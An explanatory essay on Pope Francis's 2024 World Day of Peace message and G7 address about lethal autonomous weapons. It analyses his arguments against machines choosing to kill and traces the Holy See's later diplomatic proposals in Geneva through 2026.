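# Pope Francis on autonomous weapons: the 2024 World Day of Peace message and the G7 address

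## What did Francis say about autonomous weapons in the two texts?

Pope Francis, who led the Catholic Church from 2013 until his death in April 2025, addressed governments about autonomous weapons in two texts on artificial intelligence (AI). Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human action. In his message for the World Day of Peace on 1 January 2024, Francis asked for human oversight of weapons and for an international treaty on AI. He went further in a speech on 14 June 2024 to the G7, the yearly summit of seven large industrial democracies, held that year in Puglia in southern Italy. There he asked governments to ban the use of autonomous weapons.

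### The weapons, the Holy See and the Geneva talks

According to the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), a humanitarian organisation that works in war zones, once a person switches on an autonomous weapon, its sensors compare the surroundings with a general profile of a target, and a match triggers the strike. The user therefore cannot know in advance who or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. This definition excludes a drone whose remote pilot watches a screen and picks each target.

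Diplomats usually speak of "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS, but states dispute the definition. Armies already use some autonomous weapons, but experts cited by Al-Monitor (2026) in August 2026 said there was still no confirmed case of a fully autonomous weapon directly targeting people. Francis hoped to prevent the act he rejected most flatly, a machine choosing to kill a human being.

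A pope can take such a matter to governments through the Holy See, the central government of the Catholic Church, which has diplomatic relations with states, speaks for the pope in international bodies and can join treaties. In *Video Message of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Seventy-Fifth Meeting* of the UN General Assembly, Francis (2020) mentioned that he had recently ratified an amendment to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer.

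Popes have issued a message for the World Day of Peace every 1 January since 1968. The message has less authority than an encyclical, a pope's formal teaching letter, but it has a political readership. According to *World Day of Peace 2024*, a page from a Vatican department, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, Cardinal Michael Czerny listed the usual addressees as heads of state, political authorities and civil society leaders. This time, he said, Francis was appealing to "everyone else too".

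Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly in Geneva, under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). States add rules to this treaty through protocols, each on a particular kind of weapon. One protocol banned blinding lasers before they were widely used, and the ICRC cites this as a precedent in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). According to Bruun's *Intergovernmental efforts to address the challenges posed by autonomous weapon systems*, talks on autonomous weapons began in 2014, and a group of governmental experts has led them since 2017.

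The difficulty is that the CCW's member states decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal, as the campaign group Human Rights Watch (2021) complained after a review conference that made no progress on these weapons. UN disarmament talks in general have traditionally sought consensus, whatever a body's formal rules, according to UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office. *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society* (Varella, 2024) describes how Russia used this power over the November 2024 meeting. Russia would confirm the rules of procedure only if the other states restricted the participation of observers, and the states ended up meeting informally. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the 128 member states agreed to start drafting an instrument on autonomous weapons but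 not to negotiate a binding ban.

### The World Day of Peace message

Francis had already mentioned these weapons in his 2020 message to the UN. He regretted that states were cooperating less, and thought this all the more serious because of weapons like these. In his view they change war for good, "detaching it further from human agency".

*Message of the Holy Father for the 57th World Day of Peace* (Francis, 2023) has the theme "Artificial Intelligence and Peace". It is dated 8 December 2023, and the Vatican released it at a press conference on 14 December. Most of its eight parts concern civilian life, including machine learning, disinformation, automated decisions about mortgages and asylum, the workplace, and schools. Weapons take up two paragraphs of part 6, under the heading "Shall we turn swords into ploughshares?", an allusion to the prophet Isaiah.

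Part 6 starts with weapons that people still control. Francis writes that fighting by remote control has made people less aware of the devastation these weapons cause and of how heavy a responsibility it is to use them. He thinks this has made the approach to war "even more cold and detached". He cites no evidence for this claim about the psychology of soldiers and commanders. The claim does not depend on a machine selecting a target, so it would be just as true or false of an ordinary piloted drone.

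He then says that research on LAWS, "including the weaponization of artificial intelligence", is "a cause for grave ethical concern". His concern therefore begins before anyone has built a weapon, though the phrase is not an outright condemnation.

Francis's central claim is that autonomous weapon systems "can never be morally responsible subjects". A weapon cannot be guilty of anything, so if it kills the wrong person, either a human being is to blame or nobody is. His reason is that the human capacity for moral judgement is "more than a complex collection of algorithms" and cannot be reduced to programming a machine, which remains a machine however "intelligent" it may be. If he is right, computers more capable than those of 2023 could not be morally responsible either.

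He therefore calls it imperative that weapon systems be under "adequate, meaningful and consistent human oversight". He does not define the three adjectives or explain whether "oversight" differs from the "meaningful human control" that diplomats discuss. He also leaves out the word "autonomous" here, so the demand covers remote-controlled weapons as well.

Archbishop Paul Gallagher, the Holy See's foreign minister, had already used the same words about oversight at the UN on 26 September 2023, according to The Star's *Vatican presses world leaders at UN to work on rules* (2023). He had also asked states to pause these weapons long enough to negotiate an agreement on them. Francis kept the wording on oversight in his message but dropped the request for a pause.

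In the second paragraph on weapons, Francis warns that sophisticated weapons could end up "in the wrong hands" and help terrorists or people who want to destabilise legitimate governments. This worry is separate from the argument about moral responsibility, since a terrorist who kept close personal control of a weapon would be no less dangerous. He then extends the complaint to the arms trade as a whole. He says the world has no need of technologies that end up "promoting the folly of war", and that people should use the most advanced ones to "pave the way for peace" instead of settling conflicts by violence. Taken literally, that last statement would rule out most military uses of AI, but Francis puts it as an exhortation and attaches no legal measure to it.

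In part 8 Francis urges "the global community of nations" to adopt "a binding international treaty" that regulates the development and use of AI "in its many forms". He says regulation should encourage good practices as well as prevent harmful ones, and that those who draft the rules should listen to the poor and the powerless. He does not mention weapons in this part, though a treaty on AI in all its forms could presumably cover them. He does not call for a ban on autonomous weapons anywhere in the message.

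### The G7 address

Six months later Francis raised the subject in person with heads of government at the G7 summit, becoming the first pope to attend one. El Cronista reported that Giorgia Meloni, the Italian prime minister and host of the summit, had invited him to speak in its session on AI. This was an "outreach" session, in which guests join the seven members. The guests included the leaders of Argentina, India and Brazil, according to Catholic News Service's *World needs urgent political action to guide AI, pope tells G7* (2024). En Segundos (2024) reported that Joe Biden, Emmanuel Macron, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva and Javier Milei were among his listeners.

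The prepared text, which appears in English in the Holy See Press Office's *Participation of the Holy Father Francis in the G7 at Borgo Egnazia* (2024), discusses AI in general before turning to weapons. Francis begins by saying that AI is a tool and that people have always used tools for good and bad ends, as when their ancestors used flint knives to cut hides and to kill each other. But a knife stays under the control of whoever holds it, whereas AI, if people design it that way, "can make choices independent of the person" to reach a goal.

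In the G7 address, Francis distinguishes choice from decision. A machine makes a "technical choice" among several possibilities, using fixed criteria or statistical inference. Human beings can also decide, which demands "a practical evaluation" and calls for *phronesis*, the practical wisdom of Greek philosophy. He therefore argues that decisions must always stay with people. He ends the passage by asking for human control over the choices of AI programs, because "human dignity itself depends on it".

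Francis links the next paragraph, on weapons, to this argument with the words "Precisely in this regard, allow me to insist". He calls it urgent to "reconsider the development and use" of lethal autonomous weapons "and ultimately ban their use". He says governments should start with "an effective and concrete commitment to introduce ever greater and proper human control". The paragraph ends with the sentence "No machine should ever choose to take the life of a human being."

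The request for a ban comes with a first step and, at least in English, the word "ultimately", so it leaves governments time, while the closing sentence has no timetable or exceptions. Francis asks governments to rethink the development of these weapons but to ban only their use.

Francis wrote and spoke in Italian, and the official English blurs some of his wording. The Italian text, in the Holy See Press Office's *Partecipazione del Santo Padre Francesco al G7 a Borgo Egnazia* (2024), has *per bandirne l'uso*, "so as to ban their use", with no equivalent of "ultimately". The purpose of rethinking the weapons is therefore to ban them, though greater human control is still the place to begin. Where the English has "proper" human control, the Italian has *significativo*, "meaningful", the adjective diplomats use in "meaningful human control". ANSA's *Pope says no machine can take human life*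 (2024), a news agency report from the same afternoon, translates both expressions more literally. In the Italian version of the last sentence, no machine should choose *whether* to take a life, which would rule out even a machine that weighed the question and spared the person.

Francis told the leaders that he had a long and a short version of his address and would read only the short one, according to Rome Reports' *Pope denounces use of lethal autonomous weapons*. Catholic News Service said he shortened the speech because of the time limit for speakers, and noted that the full text entered the official record.

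Francis read the paragraph on weapons aloud. The Vatican's working transcript of the speech, which the Holy See Press Office printed after the long version, contains the whole paragraph exactly as he had prepared it. The transcript includes his asides and even a slip of the tongue ("democratic" for "technocratic"), so it follows what he actually said. ANSA also quoted the paragraph at 15:22, less than half an hour after the session opened, but that is weaker evidence because a reporter could have copied it from the prepared text.

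Francis left out some of the reasoning around it when he spoke. He skipped the mention of flint knives and, more importantly, the sentences that explain what a decision is, including the reference to *phronesis*. The leaders heard him say that machines choose and human beings decide, but only the written text explained the difference.

### The two texts compared

The change between December 2023 and June 2024 lies mostly in what Francis wanted governments to do.

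| | World Day of Peace message | G7 address |
|---|---|---|
| What Francis condemns or warns against | Cold detachment in remote warfare; research on autonomous weapons, as a "grave ethical concern"; weapons in the wrong hands; the arms trade | Leaving it to a machine to choose whether a person dies |
| What he asks for | Human oversight of weapon systems; a binding treaty on AI in general | A ban on the use of autonomous weapons, starting with greater human control |
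| Of whom | The treaty, of "the global community of nations"; oversight, of nobody in particular | The leaders of the G7 and their guests |

In the World Day of Peace message, Francis calls for a treaty but not for a ban on autonomous weapons. In the G7 address, he calls for a ban but does not explicitly repeat the call for a treaty, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) pointed out the same day. The two requests are compatible, but he does not ask for a treaty banning autonomous weapons in either text.

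Francis held to the stronger wording after the summit. Less than four weeks later, in *Message of the Holy Father for the “AI Ethics for Peace” Meeting*, Francis (2024) repeated his request for a ban and the sentence about machines and human life, and he asked the participants to remind the world of both. He called it "of great symbolic importance" that they were meeting to discuss AI and peace in Hiroshima, which an American atomic bomb had destroyed in 1945.

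## Why did he hold that no machine should choose to kill, and do the reasons stand?

Francis's World Day of Peace message and G7 address contain four arguments against autonomous weapons: a machine cannot truly decide, it cannot answer for a death, it treats its victim as data, and it encourages a habit of judging everything by efficiency. He never sets these out as a single case. In the G7 address, the rule that no machine should ever choose to take a life comes straight after a passage on choice and decision. The rest of his reasoning is spread over remarks about prisons, mortgages and technology in general. Because the rule contains the word "ever", the reasons for it must also hold for machines much better than today's.

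### Choice and decision

The argument that leads directly to the rule runs as follows:

1. A machine picks among options by fixed criteria or statistical inference.
2. Taking a life calls for a decision, which is a practical evaluation of the case at hand.
3. No criteria or statistics, however complex, amount to such an evaluation.
4. So no machine should choose to take a life.

The first two steps come from the G7 address, although Francis speaks there of decisions in general. The third comes from the World Day of Peace message, where he denies that moral judgement is a matter of algorithms. *Statement of H.E. Ettore Balestrero* (Balestrero, 2024) combines these ideas. Balestrero, the Holy See's representative in Geneva, told the government experts on autonomous weapons that no set of algorithms can replicate human moral judgement, and he reminded them of the difference between a choice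 and a decision.

Aristotle understood *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, as the ability to see what a good person would do in a particular situation. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he separates it from cleverness, which is skill at finding the means to any goal, good or bad. A practically wise person also wants the right goals, and learns to want them through upbringing and habit. Rules help, but someone still has to notice which features of the case matter. On this account, a targeting program could be extremely clever and still lack practical wisdom.

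The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known opposing case, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009) and later papers. He compares robots with human soldiers, who feel fear and anger and sometimes commit crimes. He cites a US Army survey from the Iraq war in which about a tenth of soldiers and marines admitted mistreating civilians or damaging property needlessly. A robot has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until the target is confirmed, and it does not act out of revenge. Arkin expects such robots to obey the law of war better than people do, though not perfectly. If he is right, more civilians will die if people are kept in charge.

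Francis answers this later in the address, though without mentioning weapons. He says an ethical decision takes account of outcomes and also of "the values at stake and the duties that derive from those values". A lower death toll would therefore not settle the matter. The Holy See has since extended the point to the law of war. In a working paper for the November 2026 conference in Geneva, described in InfoVaticana's *La Santa Sede pide en Ginebra prohibir las armas autónomas* (2026), it argues that the duties of distinction and proportionality require "unique and irreplaceable human virtues". Proportionality is the more persuasive example, because a commander has to weigh the civilians an attack will probably kill against the military advantage it will bring, and the two have no common unit.

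George Orwell wrote that, as a volunteer in the Spanish Civil War, he had a clear view of an enemy soldier running along a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. The law of war allowed Orwell to shoot, but he did not, partly because the man looked to him like a fellow creature. A robot that obeyed the law perfectly would have fired. An engineer could write a rule for half-dressed men, but Orwell saw what mattered without one.

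This shows that practical wisdom goes beyond obeying the law, but not that soldiers usually have it, and Arkin's survey suggests that many do not. If robots did kill fewer civilians, Francis would need to explain why the civilians they would have spared should die to keep the decision human, and he does not. His defence of human decisions is also hard to apply to war. He warns against taking away people's ability "to make decisions about themselves and their lives". That is a good reason not to let software decide someone's asylum claim or job, but the target of an attack loses that ability whether a soldier or a machine selects him.

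### Who answers for a death

Francis says in the message that autonomous weapons can never be morally responsible, and concludes that people must oversee them. His argument needs an unstated premise, that someone must be able to answer for every killing. The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow had already stated that premise in "Killer Robots" (2007), a paper that still shapes the debate.

Sparrow imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have clearly surrendered. If a human pilot had done this, a court could try him for a war crime. Sparrow considers who could be held responsible for the aircraft's attack. The programmers may have warned that it could act in ways they did not foresee, and the more it learns and decides for itself, the less responsible they are for its actions. The commander who sent it did not order the attack and could not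 have predicted it, so Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame him. The machine cannot suffer, so nobody can punish it. He concludes that using such a weapon is wrong, because waging war justly requires that someone can take responsibility for the deaths, and here nobody can.

In the G7 address, Francis says that the good use of advanced AI "will not be fully under the control of either the users or the programmers", a premise that fits this argument closely. He says this immediately after the paragraph on weapons, but draws no conclusion from it about blame.

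Critics of Sparrow reply that the law often holds people liable for things they did not foresee in detail. A manufacturer is liable for a faulty product, and an officer can be guilty of sending out troops he knew he could not control. A commander who releases a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict has acted recklessly and can be held responsible for that. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens, in "Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare" (2015), suggest that a person of sufficiently high rank could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does.

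These replies succeed on liability, since a state can always name someone to pay or resign. But Sparrow's worry is about deserved blame, and a general who volunteers to be punished for an act he neither intended nor could have foreseen is closer to a scapegoat than a culprit. Still, the gap is narrower than Sparrow suggests. It remains only where everyone took proper care and the weapon still did something terrible, and ordinary weapons sometimes malfunction this way too.

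Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in May 2025, has raised a more practical version of the worry. In his first World Day of Peace message, as GMA Network reported, he said that political and military leaders increasingly "shirk responsibility" as they delegate decisions about life and death to machines. This concern stands even if a philosopher could identify someone to blame, as long as leaders find it convenient that nobody tries. Francis had made a similar point about AI in general, warning of "responsibility for those decisions concealed" and of producers evading their obligations.

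The remedy for concealment, though, is a clear chain of responsibility. Cardinal Michael Czerny described one when he presented Leo's encyclical on AI, *Magnifica humanitas*, in Sofia on 17 November 2026. According to InfoVaticana's *Czerny, al presentar «Magnifica humanitas» en Bulgaria* (2026), he said that everyone in the chain must be identifiable and verifiable, from those who design and train a system to those who authorise and use it. Champagne and Tonkens could agree with most of that. The argument from responsibility is therefore a good case for strict human control, but a weaker one for the claim that no machine should ever choose to kill.

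### People and data

Francis holds that human dignity comes from God. Near the start of the message, he cites the verse in Genesis where God creates people in his own image, and he treats their intelligence as one expression of the dignity this gives them. He later says that respect for dignity means refusing to equate a unique person with "a set of data". If a weapon that kills whoever matches a profile equates a person with data, then it violates the victim's dignity.

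Francis applies the idea to killing only indirectly, and his worked example in the address comes from criminal justice. When deciding on home confinement, some judges use software that predicts whether a prisoner will reoffend. Francis says it may draw on data including the type of offence, behaviour in prison, ethnic origin, education and credit rating. An unpaid parking fine from years ago can count against the prisoner. The prediction may carry over prejudices in the data, and the judge may in practice leave the final decision to the program. Francis's deeper objection is that people keep developing and can surprise us, which he says "a machine cannot take into account".

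Weapons make the problem worse in one respect, because killing cannot be undone. A judge can correct a mistake about home confinement, but a dead person can no longer appeal, change or surprise anyone. Francis writes in the message that algorithms must not set aside "compassion, mercy and forgiveness" or remove a person's chance to leave the past behind, which killing removes completely.

In another respect, the comparison fails. The prison software predicts what an individual will do, and fairness to the prisoner requires attention to his particular character. Soldiers attack enemies because they belong to the opposing force, and the law does not require them to find out whether a particular enemy is a reluctant conscript. A human rifleman who fires at someone because of his uniform is also acting on a kind of profile.

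The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher makes this objection in "Are Autonomous Weapons Systems a Threat to Human Dignity?" (2016). He thinks campaigners use the word dignity too freely, and he doubts that death from an autonomous weapon violates the victim's dignity more than death from a bomb dropped by a crewed aircraft. The victim is equally helpless in both cases. Landmines are an even harder case for the dignity argument, because they kill anyone who steps on them, without any judgement. If the lack of human judgement is what violates dignity, a mine violates it more than a weapon designed to tell soldiers from children.

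Defenders of the argument can accept this about mines. Most states have banned anti-personnel mines by treaty, so it is not absurd to conclude that both weapons are wrong. The bomb is a harder case for them. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who investigated unlawful killings for the UN, argued that a person facing a machine loses any chance to appeal to his killer's humanity. But people under a bomber at ten thousand metres cannot make that appeal either. The remaining difference is that the bomber's crew, or whoever sent them, at some point considered killing those people and can be ashamed of it.

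Whether that matters to the victim depends on what dignity is. Birnbacher is right if it concerns only what a person suffers. But if it also concerns how others regard a person, being killed by someone who has thought about it differs from being killed by a process in which nobody has. Amanda Sharkey, a British computer scientist, takes a sensible middle position in "Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity" (2019). She accepts that these weapons can violate dignity in several senses, but finds that other weapons do too, and advises opponents not to rely on dignity alone.

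### The technocratic paradigm and killing at a distance

Francis's remaining argument is about the people who build and use the weapons. In his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*, he criticised what he called the "technocratic paradigm", a way of thinking that treats the world as something to measure and control and counts whatever is efficient as good. In the message he says that this outlook tends to ignore "anything unrelated to its immediate interests". He contrasts it with a "sense of limit", the acceptance that human beings are mortal creatures who cannot control everything. He warns that people who try to overcome every limit with technology "risk losing control over" themselves.

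He connects this with how computers work. An algorithm can examine only what someone has put into numbers, and he believes that some part of reality can never be measured. An army that relies on algorithms will therefore tend to focus on what it can count, such as speed, hits and its own casualties, and give less weight to grief or a neighbourhood's trust. Autonomous weapons do well on the things it can count. Since the technocratic outlook offers no reason ever to stop delegating, people have to set a limit from outside it, and for Francis that limit rules out delegating the choice to kill.

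For the same reason, he objects to the coldness of remote warfare. That objection applies to artillery and long-range missiles as well as piloted drones, so accepting it would mean condemning much of modern war. The psychology is also more complicated than Francis assumes. A drone crew may watch a man with his family for days before killing him, which an artilleryman never does. In a 2014 survey of US Air Force drone operators, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that about 4 per cent reported symptoms that met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. That was lower than the rate for troops returning from deployment, but it shows that some operators were affected despite their distance from the fighting.

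That evidence weakens Francis's claim about piloted drones but helps his case against autonomous ones. If watching the victim is what troubles the operator, a weapon that needs no one to watch removes that trouble. The breadth of the complaint is also less of a problem for Francis than it would be for a diplomat who wanted to ban one kind of weapon and keep the rest, because Francis asks for human oversight of weapon systems generally and regards the whole arms trade as folly. But the argument cannot by itself explain why the absolute line should be drawn at autonomy.

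### Does the case presuppose that people may kill in war?

In his argument about decision, Francis treats the use of force as something a wise person could judge well, so he seems to presuppose that some force is legitimate, at least in self-defence. Asking for human control over killing would make little sense if every human decision to kill in war were wrong. A pacifist could support a ban on autonomous weapons to reduce killing, but would not think that human control made the remaining attacks acceptable.

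Catholic teaching has traditionally held that war can be just under certain conditions. Mathis (2026), in *Is the Catholic Church's just-war theory obsolete?*, describes just war doctrine as setting moral limits on when nations fight and how their armies behave. The Catechism, the Church's official summary of its teaching, permits armed defence only against lasting, grave and certain damage. Other means must have proved impractical or ineffective, and the defence must have a serious prospect of success and not cause worse evils than it removes. Francis had doubts about the doctrine, writing in his 2020 encyclical *Fratelli tutti* that it is "very difficult nowadays" to invoke the old criteria for a just war.

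Leo appears to have gone further. According to InfoVaticana, citing Vatican News, Czerny said in Sofia that the pope considers just war theory superseded but upholds self-defence "in the strictest sense". Some newspapers had earlier attributed the sentence "there is no just war" to *Magnifica humanitas*, but InfoVaticana notes that the encyclical does not contain it. Czerny's remark is compatible with the sentence's absence, since Leo can regard the theory as outdated without holding that all armed defence is wrong. The Catholic Herald's *Pope Leo defends military service as a ‘noble mission’*, from August 2026, also describes him as considering the doctrine outdated while praising soldiers. The German ethicist Manfred Spieker has criticised Leo's position, and the headline of PCh24.pl's *Leon XIV odrzuca doktrynę wojny sprawiedliwej?* (2026) points to an apparent inconsistency, that the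 pope brings the doctrine back indirectly.

Senior churchmen disagree about how much of just war doctrine to keep. Archbishop Gallagher told foreign correspondents in October 2026 that the Church should reformulate it and warned against a "dangerous pacifism" (InfoVaticana, *Gallagher defiende la doctrina de la guerra justa*, 2026). Cardinal Robert McElroy of Washington sees "tremendous progress" in moving nonviolence to the centre of Catholic teaching and just war away from it (McElroy, in *With Pope Leo leading, peace teaching is eclipsing just war tradition*). The case against autonomous weapons does not depend on settling this dispute, because it requires only the strict right of self-defence that Leo, on Czerny's account, still upholds.

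### How much of it can a secular reader accept?

A reader without religious belief can accept most of the argument. *Phronesis* comes from a pagan philosopher, and Sparrow's argument about responsibility does not rely on theology. Leo has called delegating lethal decisions a betrayal of the "principles of humanism". Kant defended the equal worth of persons on secular grounds, holding that people must never treat one another merely as means. Francis invites this kind of secular support in the address when he says that people who cannot agree on a single set of values can still find shared principles.

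Religious belief matters more to the claim that no machine should "ever" choose to kill. In the message, Francis writes of an "unbridgeable gap" between AI systems, "however amazing and powerful", and the human person. The belief that God gave humans a unique capacity for moral judgement is a reason to think the gap permanent. A reader who thinks moral judgement arises from physical processes in the brain lacks that reason, and may expect that engineers could one day reproduce such judgement. That reader can agree that no present machine should choose to kill and still consider the permanent rule unproven.

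### The arguments against more capable machines

Discussing students' essays in the address, Francis says that generative AI "does not develop new analyses or concepts" and only repeats what it finds, in an appealing form. This is no longer true, because in 2026 AI systems proved mathematical results that had been open problems, so they had no existing proof to repeat.

The rule about weapons does not depend on that sentence, and Francis did not have mathematical skill in mind. Aristotle observed that young people can excel at geometry but do not seem to have practical wisdom, because it requires experience of particular cases. Software can check a proof line by line, but no comparable check can confirm that a commander was right to destroy a bridge when doing so killed six civilians.

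Even so, the argument from choice and decision has weakened. Its third step, that no algorithm could amount to practical judgement, is partly a prediction about what machines will be able to do, and Francis's other prediction of that kind failed within about two years. His claim that a machine cannot take human change into account was doubtful from the start, since a program can estimate how likely a prisoner is to reform and revise the estimate as he changes. If a machine's judgements about proportionality one day matched those of the best officers, Francis's defenders would have to say that it lacked something other than good judgement. In *Machines must never decide over life and death* (2026), the theologian Elmar Nass suggests conscience and an understanding of human dignity. These may be a better basis for the argument, but a test of performance could not settle whether a machine had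 either.

The responsibility argument holds up better, because a machine can become far more capable without becoming someone a court could justly punish. If a machine could suffer punishment, an army would have the same reason to keep it out of danger as it has to protect its soldiers. The dignity argument depends on how the machine works. A more accurate weapon that still matched people against a profile would wrong them in the way Francis describes. The objection that a machine treats people only as data would be weaker against a weapon that could recognise hesitation or an attempt to surrender and hold its fire.

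The argument about the technocratic paradigm grows stronger as machines improve. Each gain in speed or accuracy gives a commander another reason to delegate, and makes the person who pauses to think look like the slow part of the system. Czerny warned of this in Sofia, saying that anyone who decides on lethal force needs time to judge and that efficiency must not dictate an irreversible decision.

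## What did he ask governments to ban?

Francis's rule about machines and killing has no exceptions, but he was less exact about what governments should do. At the G7 he asked them to "reconsider" the development and use of lethal autonomous weapons, to "ultimately ban their use", and to start by putting the weapons under greater human control. A treaty based on these words would also need a definition, a deadline and a way to detect violations. The Holy See's diplomats had been working on such details in Geneva since 2013. The version of the ban they presented there in November 2026 forbids less than Francis did in one respect and more in several others.

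### What the request leaves open

Francis asks for a ban on "so-called" lethal autonomous weapons but does not define them. If the term covers every weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, it includes the guns many warships already carry to shoot down incoming missiles automatically, but a definition limited to weapons that pick out people would exempt them. His closing sentence, about the life of a human being, favours the narrower reading, though his request for a ban uses the general term.

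He asks governments to ban only the use of these weapons, so they could "reconsider" building them and then continue. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had the same gap. It banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war but not their manufacture, and several states that joined it later built up large stocks. Further treaties in 1972 and 1993 outlawed possession. The gap could matter more with autonomous weapons, because an army that has built and tested one can start using it almost immediately.

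Francis also does not set a date for a ban. The Jesuit magazine America (2024) reported that he had called for an "outright ban". That phrase is stronger than the official English text, which includes the word "ultimately", but it is close to the Italian.

He also leaves out how anyone would check compliance. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that needs a person's approval to attack may look identical to one that does not. The difference is in the software, which armies are reluctant to show outsiders. A ban on use alone is even harder to police, since investigators would have to work out after an attack whether a person had approved it. They might be able to tell from the drone's logs, if the army kept them and handed them over unaltered.

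Francis proposes greater human control as a first step, presumably as an interim measure, but a government that wants to keep its weapons can offer it in place of a ban. Such a government could stop halfway and say it was still making progress. A government that kept increasing human control would end up with nothing to ban, because a weapon is no longer autonomous once a person has to approve each attack.

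### How the Holy See's diplomats filled the gaps

Archbishop Silvano Tomasi, then the Holy See's representative in Geneva, spoke about autonomous weapons at the yearly CCW meeting on 14 November 2013. In *Holy See Statement on Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Drones* (Tomasi, 2013), he said that these weapons were distinct from drones but raised similar questions of "grave ethical concern". Francis used the same phrase ten years later in his World Day of Peace message.

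Tomasi went further on 13 May 2014, at the first CCW meeting of experts on the subject. According to Vatican Radio's *Archb. Tomasi* (2014), he recommended precaution and prevention. He said that autonomous weapons, like any others, must pass a review under international humanitarian law, but that following its rules would not make up for their "huge deficit", a lack of human qualities needed to comply. He was arguing for stopping the weapons early, but did not yet offer a plan for a treaty.

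His successor, Archbishop Ivan Jurkovič, called for a ban on the weapons before they became a reality. The Catholic Spirit's *Vatican official*, which reports his appeal, uses a broad definition that covers any system able to select and attack targets "without human intervention", and it describes the landmine as the first example. A ban based on this definition would include the ship's gun.

For the CCW review conference of December 2021, the Holy See submitted a working paper entitled *Translating Ethical Concerns into a Normative and Operational Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. The Geneva experts used the term "normative and operational framework" for the rules they were discussing, so the Holy See was now putting its moral objections in a form that diplomats could negotiate over. Vatican News' *Holy See urges international agreement on killer robots* (2021) reports that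 the Holy See's delegate, Monsignor John Putzer, told the conference he was disappointed with the experts' results. Vatican diplomats also proposed an International Organisation for Artificial Intelligence that year. InfoVaticana describes it as a body that would supervise the development of these systems, which makes it the proposal that comes closest to addressing compliance.

Archbishop Ettore Balestrero addressed the experts on 26 August 2024, ten weeks after the G7 summit. According to Catholic News Agency's *Vatican again calls for a moratorium on killer robots* (2024), he repeated the pope's statement that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. He went further than Francis by asking for an immediate moratorium on developing and using the weapons, and for a legally binding instrument. Francis had asked governments to "ultimately" ban the use of the weapons, but his proposed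 ban did not cover their development.

The moratorium allowed some research. Aleteia's *Holy See calls on UN to end AI weapons development* (2024) reports that Balestrero accepted research into what autonomous weapons might do, in order to rule out those that would break the law of war. In practice, this research may be hard to separate from development, because engineers may have to build much of the weapon, including a targeting program, before they can find out whether it distinguishes soldiers from civilians.

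Balestrero also welcomed a conference on autonomous weapons in Vienna that April as a sign of a growing "conscience publique", according to the Holy See's text of his speech. The French term probably alludes to the Martens clause, from a treaty of 1899. Under the clause, the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience protect people in war even where no written rule applies. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can outlaw a weapon by itself, but it lets the Holy See argue that public revulsion has some legal weight even without a treaty.

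The deadline came from the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, who had called for a treaty by 2026. At the UN in 2024, the Holy See endorsed his call for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons "that function without human control or oversight". This phrase could describe all such weapons or limit the ban to some of them, and a government that keeps some supervision over its weapons would prefer the second reading. On 22 May 2025, two weeks after Leo's election, the Holy See (2025) supported a treaty by the same date and omitted the phrase.

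In January 2025, two Vatican departments issued *Antiqua et nova*, a doctrinal note on AI that Francis approved. It describes lethal autonomous weapons as able to identify and strike targets without direct human intervention. It reports his G7 request unchanged, to reconsider the development of these weapons and prohibit their use, so its position on development was more cautious than the diplomats'. It also makes an argument he had not used at the G7, that these weapons make war easier to wage and so work against the principle that war must be a last resort in legitimate self-defence.

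### Leo XIV and the working paper of November 2026

Leo gave the position the authority of an encyclical in May 2026. In *Magnifica humanitas* he writes that no one may entrust lethal or otherwise irreversible decisions to artificial systems, according to PCH24.pl's *Stolica Apostolska podkreśla* (2026). This rule covers more than autonomous weapons, because an army can leave a lethal decision to software even when a soldier fires the shot. Leo also writes that "no algorithm can make war morally acceptable", a line quoted in the American bishops' guide *Magnifica Humanitas and Warfare in the Age of AI* (USCCB, 2026).

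Presenting the encyclical on 25 May, Leo said that AI "needs to be disarmed" and compared this with the Church's long work for nuclear disarmament. The Arms Control Association's *The Pope's Historic Encyclical* (2026) quotes his explanation that AI must be freed from "logics" that make it an instrument of domination, exclusion and death. This explanation is too general to put in a treaty, although "disarmed" on its own suggests giving up weapons.

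Pope Leo was more specific on 30 October 2026, when he encouraged the states about to meet in Geneva "to take concrete steps toward banning lethal autonomous weapons" (Silverman 2026, *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks*). Unlike Francis at the G7, he spoke of banning the weapons and not just their use, but "steps toward" leaves the timing as open as Francis's "ultimately" did.

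The Holy See's diplomats wanted faster action. *Holy See renews call for moratorium on AI weapons development* (Altieri, 2026) reports that in February 2026 a Holy See representative, Monsignor Pacho, said states should "immediately" establish a moratorium on the development and use of these weapons. The Holy See repeated this in a working paper dated 19 November 2026, for the review conference in Geneva. According to Catholic Culture's *Holy See articulates position on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the paper also asked for a specific prohibition on weapons that "target human beings", and on others that "can be expected to cause accidental human casualties" when an army uses them. InfoVaticana, relaying the Vatican's news service, adds that a binding treaty would regulate the remaining autonomous weapons and that the Holy See revived its proposal for an international AI organisation.

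The diplomats kept Francis's main ideas: people are more than data, moral judgement is not calculation, and a person must control the use of force. They added the calls for a halt to development, a treaty and a supervising body. They also warned that the algorithms of opposing armies could react to each other and escalate a conflict before anyone could stop it, a danger Francis had not mentioned at the G7.

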